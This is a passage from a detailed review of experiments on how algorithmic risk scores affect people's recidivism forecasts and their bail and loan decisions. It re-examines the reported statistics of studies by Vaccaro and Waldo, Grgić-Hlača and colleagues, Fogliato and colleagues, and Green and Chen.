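The second experiment used the same 40 defendants and the same questions. One group saw each COMPAS score lowered by three points, but never below 0, and the other saw it raised by three, but never above 10. A defendant with a true score of 5 appeared as a 2 to one group and as an 8 to the other. Vaccaro and Waldo had altered the scores themselves, so they knew how far each one was from the tool's real output.

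Participants who saw the lowered scores gave defendants an average rating of 3.88 (95% confidence interval 3.39 to 4.36). Those who saw the raised scores gave an average of 5.96 (5.36 to 6.56). The difference of 2.08 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Vaccaro and Waldo describe the first group's ratings as 42.3% lower than the second's. This figure matches the difference between the two averages divided by their midpoint (2.08 ÷ 4.92 = 0.423). Dividing by the second group's average, as is usual, makes the first group's ratings 35% lower.

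They also report an average anchoring index of 56.71%. The usual anchoring index is the difference between two groups' answers divided by the difference between the numbers they saw. If two groups start from similar estimates and each moves 40% of the way to its score, their answers will differ by about 40% of the gap between the scores. The index therefore measures how much the scores influenced people, even though nobody recorded their estimates before they saw the scores.

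The published averages do not fit an index of 56.71%. An index of 35% to 45% fits them better. The lowered and raised scores were six points apart for defendants with a true score from 3 to 7. Because scores were limited to between 0 and 10, the gap was five points for a true score of 2 or 8, four for a 1 or 9, and three for a 10. A gap of six points would give an index of 35%, a gap of five would give 42%, and even a gap of four would give only 52%. To reach 56.71%, at least a third of the 40 defendants would have needed a true score of 10, with the rest at 1 or 9, which is very unlikely in a random draw. Vaccaro and Waldo averaged the index defendant by defendant, which could raise it somewhat if ratings moved most where the two scores were closest. They give no formula, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

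An error of three points in the score would still cause an error of more than one point in the average person's rating.

Whether this is a cognitive bias is less clear. Vaccaro and Waldo call the effect anchoring and compare it with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who had people spin a rigged wheel and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African. The average guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Unlike a number from a wheel, a COMPAS score is normally relevant to the question, and participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had changed it. People who are right 54% of the time might sensibly move their estimates much more than 40% of the way towards those of a tool that is right 65% of the time.

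Participants also had to rate defendants on the same sort of scale that COMPAS uses, so a person who didn't know what separates a 4 from a 6 could reasonably have used the printed score as a guide. Some of the shift in ratings may therefore reflect how people used the scale rather than what they believed about the defendant. According to Vaccaro, participants noticed the score's influence only some of the time, which fits anchoring but also fits this explanation.

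Vaccaro and Waldo expect judges to respond in much the same way. Among other evidence, they cite an experiment in which judges rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave five months on average, and those who rolled a high number gave eight. Irrelevant numbers evidently influence even experienced judges. But the experiment did not test how much weight judges give a familiar risk score when they also have the rest of the case file.

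Vaccaro and Waldo did not report how accurate people were with the altered scores, so their conclusion that people may be unable to compensate when an algorithm fails is an inference from the ratings. The inference is plausible because the ratings moved so far in both directions, but the experiment does not show how many correct predictions became wrong because of the altered scores.

### Advice after a first answer

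Participants in both of these experiments saw the score before they answered, so there is no way to tell which answers it changed. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) had participants answer before they saw the score. Their main study had 103 US participants, recruited through the online research website Prolific. All had said in their profiles that they had served on a jury, but only 74% said so again when the researchers asked.

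Each participant read 50 Broward County profiles. For each one, they predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a computer program's prediction, with their own answer still visible, and answered both questions again. The researchers did not pay them for accuracy or tell them whether they had been right.

Because the COMPAS formula is secret, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues replaced it with a simple statistical model trained on ProPublica's data. They told participants that the model was similar to the program used by judges in Broward County. For each defendant, participants saw the model's prediction of whether the person would commit a crime, with a reminder that the model was right for 68% of defendants. This was its accuracy on the 50 cases, where it made 16 errors. In 12 of those errors, it predicted no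 crime and the defendant reoffended. In all 16, the model's unaltered prediction failed to match what the defendant did.

People changed their answers in only 390 of 5,150 cases (7.6%), and followed the advice in 340 of those. Changes were rare partly because 72% of first answers already agreed with the program. When the first answer disagreed, people switched to the program's answer 23% of the time.

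The changes raised accuracy slightly, from 60.2% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 72 correct answers. Changing a yes-or-no answer either fixes a mistake or creates one, so about 230 of the 390 changes must have fixed mistakes and about 160 must have created them. Participants would have reached 68% accuracy if they had adopted all the advice.

The researchers also concluded that people respond more to advice that a defendant will not reoffend, because 260 of the changes were towards "no" and only 130 towards "yes", but their counts suggest another interpretation.

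| Program's advice | Disagreed before advice | Disagreed after advice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 309 | 229 | 26% |
| Will not reoffend | 1,149 | 939 | 18% |

Participants initially predicted reoffending much more often than the program did, so they had many more chances to change a "yes" to a "no". Among those who disagreed with the program, people switched more often when it predicted that a defendant would reoffend than when it predicted that the defendant would not. The apparent leniency therefore seems to come mostly from participants' initial predictions.

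It is unclear whether participants could tell good advice from bad. Their final answers matched the advice more often when the program's prediction later came true, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between the 50 individual cases. Participants departed from the advice more often when the defendant's real COMPAS score was near the middle of the scale. They had not seen that score, but they had read many of the same facts, and a profile that is hard for a tool to classify is likely to divide people as well.

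The advice may have affected participants' confidence even when they didn't change their answers. They were about one point more confident, on the seven-point scale, when the program's prediction matched their first answer than when it did not. Some of that gap may be because the cases where the two matched were easier. If the advice caused any of it, a wrong prediction that matched a person's own mistake would have made them more confident in that mistake.

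Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to get people to use the advice more, in follow-up studies with groups of 20. Neither telling participants the real outcome after every case nor changing the program's early accuracy made a detectable difference. The advice was right in 16 of the first 20 cases for one group and only 8 for another, but the second group was not significantly less likely to follow it. That is discouraging, even though the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

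Paying people for correct answers did not change how often they revised either, but paying them to agree with the program raised the share of changed answers from about 8% to about 14% or 15%, depending on the terms. Under the stricter terms, going against the program made sense only for people who were at least 86% sure of their own answer. Under the looser terms, 43% was enough, so people who thought their own answer was probably right should have kept it. The effects of the two sets of terms were statistically indistinguishable, so participants seem to have responded more to the message that they should follow the program than to the payoffs. Accuracy was 64.5% under the stricter terms, 61.3% under the looser ones, and 61.6% without any payment for performance.

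The researchers acknowledge that repeatedly reminding participants that the program was right only 68% of the time may have reduced its influence. Vaccaro and Waldo gave no accuracy figure, which is one reason to be careful about comparing the two sets of results. The possible effect of the reminder also raises the question of what a fuller warning would do.

### Testing the Wisconsin warning

The one-sentence warning in Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment was only part of what Wisconsin requires. Bradley's opinion requires five points, including the three already described. The other two are that the scores describe groups and cannot identify particular high-risk individuals, and that COMPAS is meant to help the corrections department make decisions after sentencing.

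A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* on Bradley's opinion predicted that these warnings would not work. It argued that they gave judges no idea how strong the criticisms were, so judges would not know how much to discount a score. Judges could not work this out because the formula was secret. They were also under pressure to use the tools, and a score might anchor their judgment without their noticing. The comment favored stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose methods are secret.

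Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) ran a much larger test of the court's remedy in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They had 878 American laypeople with jury experience judge 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed people's confidence and their estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, but not their decisions about whether to grant bail. People also became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

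Several variations produced essentially the same result. Rewriting the warnings in plain language did not help, and neither did adding information about how inaccurate the predictions were. The second of these variations partly addresses the complaint that the official text leaves out the strength of the criticism. To test whether people were simply sticking to a decision they had already made, the researchers ran a version in which participants saw the prediction before deciding anything, and the warnings still had no effect on bail. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes made no difference either.

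Engel and Grgić-Hlača eventually got people to follow the advice less by combining feedback and payment for accuracy with strong graphical warnings. But people discounted the advice more when it was closer to the truth, which made their decisions worse. A court that judged the warnings by whether they made people sceptical would still count them as a success.

Warnings about an AI system's errors did reduce how much people adopted the system's biases in three experiments on a medical task (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). But readers of a five-line criminal profile have very little to help them tell bad advice from good. A judge with a full file may have more, though none of the experiments on the Wisconsin warning described here tested judges.

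### Why ratings move when answers do not

In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, the warnings changed estimates of risk but did not change decisions. Scores can have the same uneven effect, which Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) measured in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. They asked people recruited on Mechanical Turk for a percentage and a yes-or-no prediction about offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. About half of the participants answered both questions before seeing a risk tool's percentage, and could then revise their answers.

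On average, participants moved their percentage estimates 37% of the way to the tool's estimate, close to the influence implied by Vaccaro and Waldo's averages. They changed their yes-or-no answers in only 10.2% of cases.

Much of the difference is arithmetic, because a yes-or-no answer changes only if the estimate crosses the person's threshold for "yes". The table shows which starting estimates would lead to a different answer if that threshold were 50% and the person moved their estimate 37% of the way to the score.

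| Score shown | Starting estimates that cross the line | Change of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% to 73% | yes to no |
| 30% | 50% to 62% | yes to no |
| 45% | 50% to 53% | yes to no |
| 70% | 38% to 50% | no to yes |
| 90% | 27% to 50% | no to yes |

Someone whose initial estimate is 20% will raise it to 38.5% after seeing a score of 70%, but will still answer "no". A moderate score can therefore change almost everyone's rating but very few answers.

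How far apart the person and the tool are at the start also matters. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people's estimates differed from the tool's by an average of 18.8 percentage points before they saw the tool's estimate and 13.3 afterwards. Influence is measured as a share of the gap, and here an influence of 37% meant that people ended up only 5.5 points closer on average.

Only about a third of participants consistently used 50% as their cutoff for predicting a new arrest. Participants predicted one in 26% of the cases in which they had put its probability below 50%. A person could therefore lower an estimate from 60% to 45% after seeing the score and still predict a new arrest.

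This looseness helps to explain why agreement between people's yes-or-no answers and the tool's rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%, even though 10.2% of answers changed. About a third of the changes must therefore have been away from the tool's prediction. Participants saw the tool's percentage but not a verdict. Someone who began at 30% and saw a score of 45% might have moved up a little and switched to "yes", although the researchers counted any score below 50% as a "no". In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, where the program announced a verdict, only 13% of the changes went against it.

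Participants overestimated how often they revised their yes-or-no predictions. On average, they told Fogliato and colleagues that they had done so in 34% of cases, more than three times the real figure. Asking people whether a score influenced them is therefore not a reliable substitute for recording what they predict without it.

Vaccaro and Waldo's two results are compatible. Their first experiment measured the accuracy of yes-or-no answers, in which corrections and new mistakes can cancel out, while their second measured ratings, which can show small changes in judgment. The second also used a stronger manipulation, comparing scores up to six points apart on a ten-point scale. Its average ratings fell on either side of the midpoint of the rating scale, so the altered scores may well have changed many yes-or-no answers too. Participants gave a yes-or-no answer for every defendant, but Vaccaro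 and Waldo published only the ratings.

The distinction matters in court because not every pretrial decision is a choice between two options. When a judge chooses only between release and jail, a modest error in a score should matter mainly for defendants near the judge's threshold for detention. But judges also decide how much bail to set, how often a person must report and how strictly to supervise them. A shift of a few points in perceived risk could affect these decisions without crossing any threshold. None of these experiments asked participants to make such decisions.

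## Green and Chen: forecasts and release decisions with a score on screen

A judge at a bail hearing has to estimate what the defendant will do and then decide whether that risk justifies jail. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied how a pretrial score affects the estimate. Participants forecast more accurately with the score than without it, but less accurately than the score alone, and they responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race. In a later experiment, some participants made release decisions instead, and the score changed those decisions in ways that its effect on forecasts did not explain. Participants in both experiments were laypeople recruited on Mechanical Turk. The scores were genuine, so their errors were predictions that did not match what the defendant did.

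### Forecasts with and without the score

The score came from a model almost identical to the five-fact model Green and Chen used later in 2019 to compare six ways of presenting a score. They rounded its estimates to the nearest 10%, which gave scores from 10% to 60%. Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to commit a violation.

Green and Chen drew 500 defendants (303 black and 197 white), of whom 29.8% had committed a violation. Each of the 554 participants read 25 short profiles giving the five facts the model used plus the defendant's race and sex, and forecast the chance of a violation in steps of 10%. A control group of 250 people saw only the profiles. The other 304 saw the score on the same screen as the profile, so they saw it before making their forecast. Everyone earned $2, plus eight cents times the Brier reward for each forecast.

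| Source of the forecast | Average Brier reward | False positive rate (50% cutoff) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the profile only | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the profile and score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

All differences between rows are statistically significant. Measured by Brier reward, seeing the score closed about 59% of the gap between unaided people and the tool. Vaccaro and Waldo had found no such benefit, but their study covered 40 defendants and counted only yes-or-no answers. Green and Chen collected 13,850 percentage forecasts about 500 defendants, so they could detect much smaller improvements.

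Participants could have earned similarly high rewards by giving the same answer every time. Answering 50% would have earned 0.750, almost as much as the control group earned. Answering 30%, which requires knowing only the overall violation rate, would have earned about 0.791, slightly more than the average participant who had both the profile and the score.

Unaided participants often guessed far too high, which may explain much of the improvement. When the score was below the control group's average forecast, the gap averaged 25 percentage points, compared with only 11 points when it was above.

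Over their 25 cases, 24% of the participants who saw scores earned more than they would have by copying every score, and 64% earned less. Some of the 24% were probably lucky, since 25 outcomes are too few to establish skill. Participants had little financial reason to defer to the tool, because copying every score would have raised the average bonus by only about four cents.

Green and Chen asked participants how they had used the scores, and 156 described a strategy. About half said they started from the score and adjusted it, while 37% said they formed their own view first, even though the score was already on the screen. Both groups had an average reward of 0.79. The ten people who copied the score averaged 0.81, and the nine who ignored it averaged 0.77. The last two groups are tiny, and people chose their own strategies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

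### Judging one's own accuracy and the tool's

A person who can tell when a score is unreliable could use it selectively. To test for this ability, Green and Chen asked participants at the end of the session to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their own forecasts, the tool's accuracy and its fairness. They compared these ratings with what had happened in the 25 cases each participant saw, adjusting for personal characteristics and other survey answers.

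More confident participants earned lower rewards (p = 0.019). The tool's average reward ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 depending on which cases a participant judged, but participants' ratings of its accuracy had no significant relationship with that reward. The researchers also found no relationship between fairness ratings and the difference between the tool's false positive rates for black and white defendants. Participants were better at judging how much the score had influenced them, and their answers generally matched the measured influence.

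Green and Chen concluded that it is unrealistic to expect people to know when to rely on a score. The confidence result supports this conclusion, but the test of whether participants could judge the tool's accuracy was nearly impossible to pass. Participants never learned what the defendants had done. They all saw the same tool, and its average reward across sets of 25 cases varied about as much as it would by luck alone. A participant for whom the tool scored 0.69 had mostly drawn defendants with unlikely outcomes, and could not have learned this from the profiles. The experiment did not test altered scores.

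Fogliato and colleagues did give participants feedback on the first 14 of 40 cases. Participants' estimates of their own accuracy on those cases had a correlation of 0.49 with their real accuracy. On the later cases, without feedback, the correlation was about zero, and participants thought they had been right 66% of the time but were right 58% of the time. The correlation on the first 14 cases may only show that participants remembered roughly how many answers the screen had marked as correct.

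### Unequal responses by race

Green and Chen looked in two ways for "disparate interactions," their term for responses to a score that raise forecasts more for black defendants or lower them more for white defendants.

Green and Chen calculated the score's influence on forecasts for each defendant, starting from the control group's average unaided forecast. Influence averaged 0.61 overall. When the score was lower than that average, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the score was higher, its influence was 25.9% greater for black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54), a gap of 0.14 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.25.

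The effect is small in percentage points. Higher scores raised the average forecast by 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The difference was significant (p = 0.003) when Green and Chen analysed every forecast separately instead of averaging by defendant. But that analysis treats many forecasts about the same defendant as independent evidence, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

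The other approach was to take the score as the starting point and count how often participants went above or below it.

| Forecast compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Above | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Below | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Participants were 36.4% more likely to forecast risk above the score for a black defendant than for a white one, and 21.5% less likely to forecast risk below it. Both differences are eight percentage points. On average, forecasts were 2.4 points above the score for black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants.

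Much of this pattern may come from counting the same facts twice. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more arrests and convictions or a previous failure to appear, and the black defendants had more of these on average. But the model had already used those facts. Someone who sees a score of 40% that is partly due to a missed court date, and then adds ten points for the missed date, has counted it twice. Once Green and Chen accounted for these and other characteristics, race had no significant relationship with departures from the score. Race remained significant in their analysis of influence when the score was higher than the unaided average, so the evidence for a direct effect of race is mixed.

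The table also lacks a comparison with people who never saw a score, whose forecasts might have differed from the score by race just as much or more. The 36.4% figure therefore describes a racial difference among people who saw the score, but it doesn't show that the score caused it. The influence figures do use a control group, and they point to a smaller effect. The score also improved forecasts by a similar proportion for both races, closing 59% of the gap in reward for black defendants and 60% for white defendants.

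Green and Chen (2020) report in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that disparate interactions appeared again under all six conditions of their later study. But Fogliato and colleagues looked for the effect using Pennsylvania cases and did not find it.

### Separating the forecast from the decision

A forecast of what a defendant will do can be right or wrong. A release decision depends on that forecast and on how much risk is acceptable, given the defendant's right to liberty and the harm jail does to them and their family. Two judges could agree that someone has a 40% chance of a violation and still disagree about whether to release them.

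A score could therefore affect a decision in two ways. Suppose someone would have released a defendant but chooses detention after seeing a score. The score may have raised their estimate of the risk from 40% to 60%, or they may still think the risk is 40% but now consider that too high. Comparing decisions made with and without a score cannot distinguish these explanations.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied forecasts and decisions separately in an experiment with 2,140 laypeople. Of these, 1,040 considered pretrial release and 1,100 considered applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, the researchers randomly assigned participants to make either forecasts or decisions, with or without scores. About a quarter made percentage forecasts for 40 people each,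 and the rest made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people each. The pretrial cases came from a pool of 300 defendants. A tutorial explained the main considerations in each kind of decision, including those other than risk. The score was a percentage with no recommendation.

No participant both forecast risk and made release decisions, because asking people for a risk estimate might make them think more about risk. To estimate how risky a defendant seemed to the people making release decisions, Green and Chen averaged other participants' forecasts for the same defendant. They call this average the perceived risk, and they calculated it separately for participants who saw the score and those who didn't, using about 18 forecasts for each average.

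They then fitted a curve relating perceived risk to the chance of detention:

log-odds of detention = a + b × perceived risk

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of detention divided by the chance of release. In the model, a sets how likely detention is when perceived risk is zero, and b sets how steeply that likelihood rises with perceived risk. If the score only changed people's forecasts, a and b would be the same with and without it, and a defendant who seemed less risky would move down the same curve. A different curve would suggest that people were treating the same perceived risk differently.

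### The effect on pretrial detention

The score improved the forecasts, raising the average Brier reward from 0.72 to 0.75. Perceived risk fell slightly, from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. But only 59% of the individual defendants whose perceived risk fell also had a lower detention rate.

The curve also changed. With perceived risk measured in units of ten percentage points, a fell from −2.74 to −3.88 and b rose from 0.60 to 0.87. The table gives the resulting chances of detention.

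| Perceived risk | Detention without score | Detention with score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% |

At the same perceived risk, participants who saw scores were less likely to detain someone than participants who saw none if that risk was below about 42%, and more likely if it was above.

Green and Chen used models of the participants' forecasts and decisions to simulate outcomes for 4,375 other defendants. When they let the score change only the forecasts, detention rates did not change significantly for either race. When they also let it change how people turned risk into decisions, detention fell by a further 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for black defendants, so the gap between black and white detention rates grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

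A steeper curve can widen the racial gap in detention rates even when it is the same for black and white defendants, because it magnifies any difference in perceived risk. Among participants who saw scores, perceived risk averaged about 36% for white defendants and 41% for black defendants. On the original curve, people with those two risks would have detention rates of 36% and 43%, a gap of seven points. On the steeper curve, both rates would be lower, at 32% and 42%, but the gap would be ten points.

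The participants' actual decisions also suggest a wider gap, though the published figures for its size are inconsistent. Average detention rates fell from 47.7% to 45.5% for black defendants and from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants, which would widen the gap from 9.0 to 9.6 points. Green and Chen also report an increase from 8.8 to 10.4 points without explaining the discrepancy.

In the pretrial simulation, the change in decision-making did raise the share of decisions that matched the outcome (detaining people who committed violations and releasing people who did not) from 57.7% to 60.4%. The score might appeal to someone concerned mainly with the number of people in jail, but not to someone concerned mainly with racial equality.

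### Did people really give risk more weight?

Green and Chen interpret the steeper curve as evidence that the score made participants more sensitive to risk. But when asked afterwards to divide 100 points among four aims that a judge might consider, including freedom and preventing crime through detention, people who had seen scores answered much as those who had not. The researchers take this to mean that participants were unaware of the change.

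Their priorities may also have stayed the same. The perceived risk is an average, and without a score, people's forecasts for the same defendant varied widely, with an average standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Suppose everyone detains any defendant whose risk they put above 45%, and their estimates for one defendant follow a bell curve around 60%. With a standard deviation of 22 points, about 75% of people would choose detention. If seeing the same score reduced the standard deviation to 15 points, about 84% would. For a defendant with an average estimate of 30%, the same change would lower detention from 25% to 16%.

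This is close to the pattern in the table, although nobody in the example changed their cutoff. Green and Chen considered a related explanation, that scores made people more confident in their estimates, but found no change in reported confidence. People can still agree more without feeling more confident. Under either explanation, detention would depend more strongly on perceived risk, so the effect on defendants would be similar.

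### When better forecasts bring no benefit

The loan experiment gives a clearer example of better forecasts failing to improve decisions. Without a score, participants put the average applicant's risk of default at 38.5%. With a score, their estimate fell to 24.3%, much closer to the true rate of 15.3%, and their Brier reward rose from 0.75 to 0.83. If participants had kept the same attitude to risk, they should have approved many more loans, but the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%.

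In the simulation, better forecasts alone lowered rejections from 22.2% to 14.9% and raised the share of decisions that matched the outcome from about 71% to 75.6%. Adding the change in how people responded to risk raised rejections to 23.2% and returned the share of matching decisions to about 71%. At a perceived risk of 30%, participants rejected about 9% of applicants when they saw no score and 19% when they saw one.

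Green and Chen attribute this to greater caution about risk, but inattention could explain part of it. They paid forecasters a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy but gave decision-makers none. Decision-makers may therefore have given the score less attention and continued to see applicants as riskier than forecasters did. Green and Chen accept that the score might have affected decision-makers less, but argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell had higher rejection rates with the score. However, if the score had little effect on decisions, chance alone would raise the rejection rate for about half of the applicants and lower it for the rest.

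In either case, a tool that greatly improved forecasts did not lead to more loans or better-matched decisions. Testing only the forecasts would not have revealed this, or the wider racial gap in the pretrial setting, where the change in forecasts alone had almost no effect on simulated detention.

Real sentencing decisions also depend on more than forecasts. Fogliato and colleagues compared Pennsylvania judges' decisions with later arrests among people convicted of drug offences. Judges imprisoned 68% of those charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although the rearrest rates were almost the same (47% and 45%). Under Pennsylvania's guidelines, judges are supposed to consider the seriousness of the crime, so the difference is not necessarily a mistake. Bail decisions follow different rules, but a judge who knew a defendant's exact risk would still have to decide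 whether it was high enough to justify jail.

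## Green and Chen: answering before or after seeing the score

In a larger study later in 2019, Green and Chen tested whether laypeople forecast better if they commit to an answer before seeing the score than if they see the score first. The answer-first group did better, but only by a tiny amount. Most of that group's advantage over people who saw no scores was already present in their first answers, before they saw the current defendant's score. The scores were the tool's real estimates, so the only known errors were cases where the prediction didn't match the outcome. The experiment therefore did not test whether answering first protects people from an altered score.

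### Six ways of presenting a score

The pretrial part of the experiment had 1,156 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each read 40 short profiles, drawn at random from a pool of 300 real defendants, and estimated the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. They answered on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The tool was the five-fact model described earlier, which had an AUC of 0.66, and its estimates were rounded to the nearest 10%. The profiles gave the same five facts, plus the defendant's race and sex.

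To protect privacy, Green and Chen used only defendants whose profile matched that of at least two other people in the records. The 300 defendants were about three years younger on average than the full set of released defendants, and a slightly higher share had committed a violation (32.3%, compared with 29.8%).

Green and Chen assigned participants at random to six conditions.

| Condition | People | What participants saw |
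|---|---|---|
| No score | 191 | The profile only |
| Score shown | 200 | The profile and the score together |
| Pre-filled answer | 195 | The same, with the answer form already set to the score |
| Answer-first | 186 | The profile, then, after a forecast, the score and a chance to revise |
| Explanation | 174 | The profile, the score and the facts that had pushed it notably up or down |
| Outcome feedback | 210 | The profile and score, then, after each forecast, what the defendant had done |

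Green and Chen tested the pre-filled form because some agencies similarly treat the score as the presumptive answer and require a reason for departing from it. They hoped that explanations would stop people from counting facts twice. They included the answer-first condition because earlier research suggested that people judge better when they study a case in a structured way before forming an overall view.

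Another 732 people predicted whether borrowers would default on loans, under the same six conditions and with help from a tool that had an AUC of 0.71.

### A very small difference

The table gives the average Brier reward in the conditions that matter most for the question of order. It also gives the "gain", Green and Chen's measure of how much of the distance between unaided people and the tool a condition covered:

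gain = (condition's reward − no-score reward) ÷ (tool's reward − no-score reward)

A gain of 0 means people did no better than those without a score, and a gain of 1 means they matched the tool. For the answer-first condition in the pretrial task, the gain is (0.782 − 0.750) ÷ (0.803 − 0.750), or about 0.60.

| | Pretrial reward | Pretrial gain | Loan reward | Loan gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
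| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.464 | 0.802 | 0.682 |
| Answer-first (final answers) | 0.782 | 0.603 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.751 | 0.011 | 0.779 | 0.327 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

The pre-filled form and the explanations made no significant difference compared with just showing the score, but answering before seeing the score did (p = 0.041 in the pretrial task and p = 0.019 in the loan task).

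In the pretrial task, answering first had little effect on the reward, though the effect looks large when measured by the gain. The reward rose by only 0.008, or 1%, while the gain rose by 30%, from 0.464 to 0.603. The increase in reward was worth less than two cents per participant over the whole session. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.03. If rewards followed a bell curve, a forecast picked at random from the answer-first group would earn a higher reward than one from the score-first group about 51% of the time.

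As in the previous experiment, answering 30% every time would have worked about as well. It would have earned an average of 0.781 on these 300 cases, almost exactly what the answer-first group earned. The tool's predictions would have earned only 0.022 more.

The p-value may also be too low. The two groups had 386 people, who made 15,440 final forecasts. An effect of d = 0.03 gives a p-value near 0.04 only if every forecast counts as a separate observation. But one person's forecasts are not independent, because someone who guesses too high for one defendant tends to do so for others. With people as the unit, the same d would give a p-value of about 0.77.

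A later experiment suggests how much this matters. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, repeated the no-score and answer-first conditions with the same 300 defendants and new participants, who each judged 50. (Chen was an author of both studies.) They calculated uncertainty by participant, and the margin of error for the answer-first group's reward was ±0.007. If people in the original experiment varied as much, the margin for the difference between its two groups would be about ±0.01, slightly more than the difference of 0.008.

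The pretrial result alone is therefore weak evidence that order matters. The loan result strengthens the case somewhat, because the difference was in the same direction and a little larger. But Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders in their experiment.

Green and Chen also estimated that people who saw the score from the start would have needed a tool about 0.9% better to match the answer-first group. They based this estimate on a comparison of each participant's reward on a forecast with the tool's reward on the same forecast. Those rewards rise and fall together largely because they depend on the same outcome. For example, both usually drop when a low-risk defendant misses court. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a better tool.

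### Better answers before the score appeared

Green and Chen recorded both answers from each person in the answer-first condition. The first answers averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score, although both groups had only the defendant's profile when they answered. Revising after seeing the score added 0.010. About 69% of the group's advantage over the no-score group (0.022 of 0.032) was therefore already present in the answers people gave before seeing the current defendant's score. In the loan task, the share was 75%.

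The first answers were also nearly as accurate as the forecasts of people who had the score in front of them, which averaged 0.774.

The most likely explanation is that participants learned from the scores of earlier defendants. First answers improved over the 40 pretrial cases (p = 0.015), and in the loan task they improved sharply after the first case. People can't learn much about what predicts default from a single score, but they can learn that the tool's estimates are lower than their own. In Green and Chen's previous experiment, unaided participants often guessed far too high, so just giving lower numbers would have raised their rewards.

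Learning from the scores better explains why people who answered first did better than those who saw no scores than why they did better than the score-first group, who saw just as many scores. Perhaps people learn more from a score after committing to a number. Someone who answers 60% and then sees a score of 30% receives a correction, but if they had seen the score first, they might never have noticed that they would have guessed higher. Green and Chen could have tested this by hiding the scores from both groups for the last few defendants.

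Another possible explanation is that people in the answer-first condition considered every defendant twice, which gave them a chance to fix a misreading or a careless click even if they learned nothing from the score. They may also have taken more care over the first answer because they knew a comparison was coming. None of the six conditions had people see the score, answer and then answer again, which would have separated the effect of order from the effect of a second attempt. In the repeat by Noti and Chen, the answer-first group took about three minutes longer than the no-score group over 50 defendants. That is less than four seconds per defendant, including time to read the score, so any second look was brief.

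### Learning the task or copying the tool

Noti and Chen confirmed that the answer-first condition beats having no score. Both groups did worse than in the original experiment, with average rewards of 0.770 and 0.719, but the gain was about 0.61, almost the same as before. They did not include a condition that showed everyone the score from the start, so they did not retest the effect of order.

Their evidence on learning is mixed. In the answer-first condition, 58.0% of first answers were at least as close to the outcome as the tool's estimate, compared with 52.5% of answers from people who never saw a score. But this measure counts ties as successes, so people who learned to guess the tool's number would do better on it without becoming more accurate. When Noti and Chen compared first answers directly with what the defendants did, the answer-first group did not significantly outperform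 the no-score group on both of the reward measures.

Some of the learning does look like copying. The tool never estimated 0%. People without scores gave that answer 10.5% of the time, but people in the answer-first condition gave it only about 2% of the time. Their first answers were also distributed more like the tool's estimates than the answers in any other condition were.

Noti and Chen regard the forecasts of 0% as a human strength that people lost by watching the tool, because those forecasts earned more than people's forecasts did on average. That comparison favors the forecasts of 0%, since people presumably gave them to defendants with short records, who are easier for anyone to predict. Noti and Chen acknowledge that it is unclear whether people beat the tool on those cases.

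Green and Chen also used the first answer to decide whether to show a score. A program used the profile, the person's answer and the tool's estimate to predict which of the two forecasts would be closer to the outcome. It showed the tool's estimate only when it predicted that the tool would be closer, which was the case for 37% of forecasts. People's final answers earned 0.781, compared with 0.770 when they saw every score. A different group that received advice at random times earned only 0.755, so showing fewer scores was not enough to produce the improvement.

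The program also made the advice more persuasive. The average influence of a score was 0.81, compared with 0.32 in the ordinary answer-first condition. Participants may have been swayed by reading that their forecast was likely to have a high error. However, influence was also high (0.77) in the group that received advice at random, whose message contained no such criticism. Within that group, people who happened to receive less advice tended to follow it more closely. The stronger influence would be a drawback if a score were corrupted, since the program might lead someone to move from a sound forecast toward the wrong score.

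### Why feedback made forecasts worse

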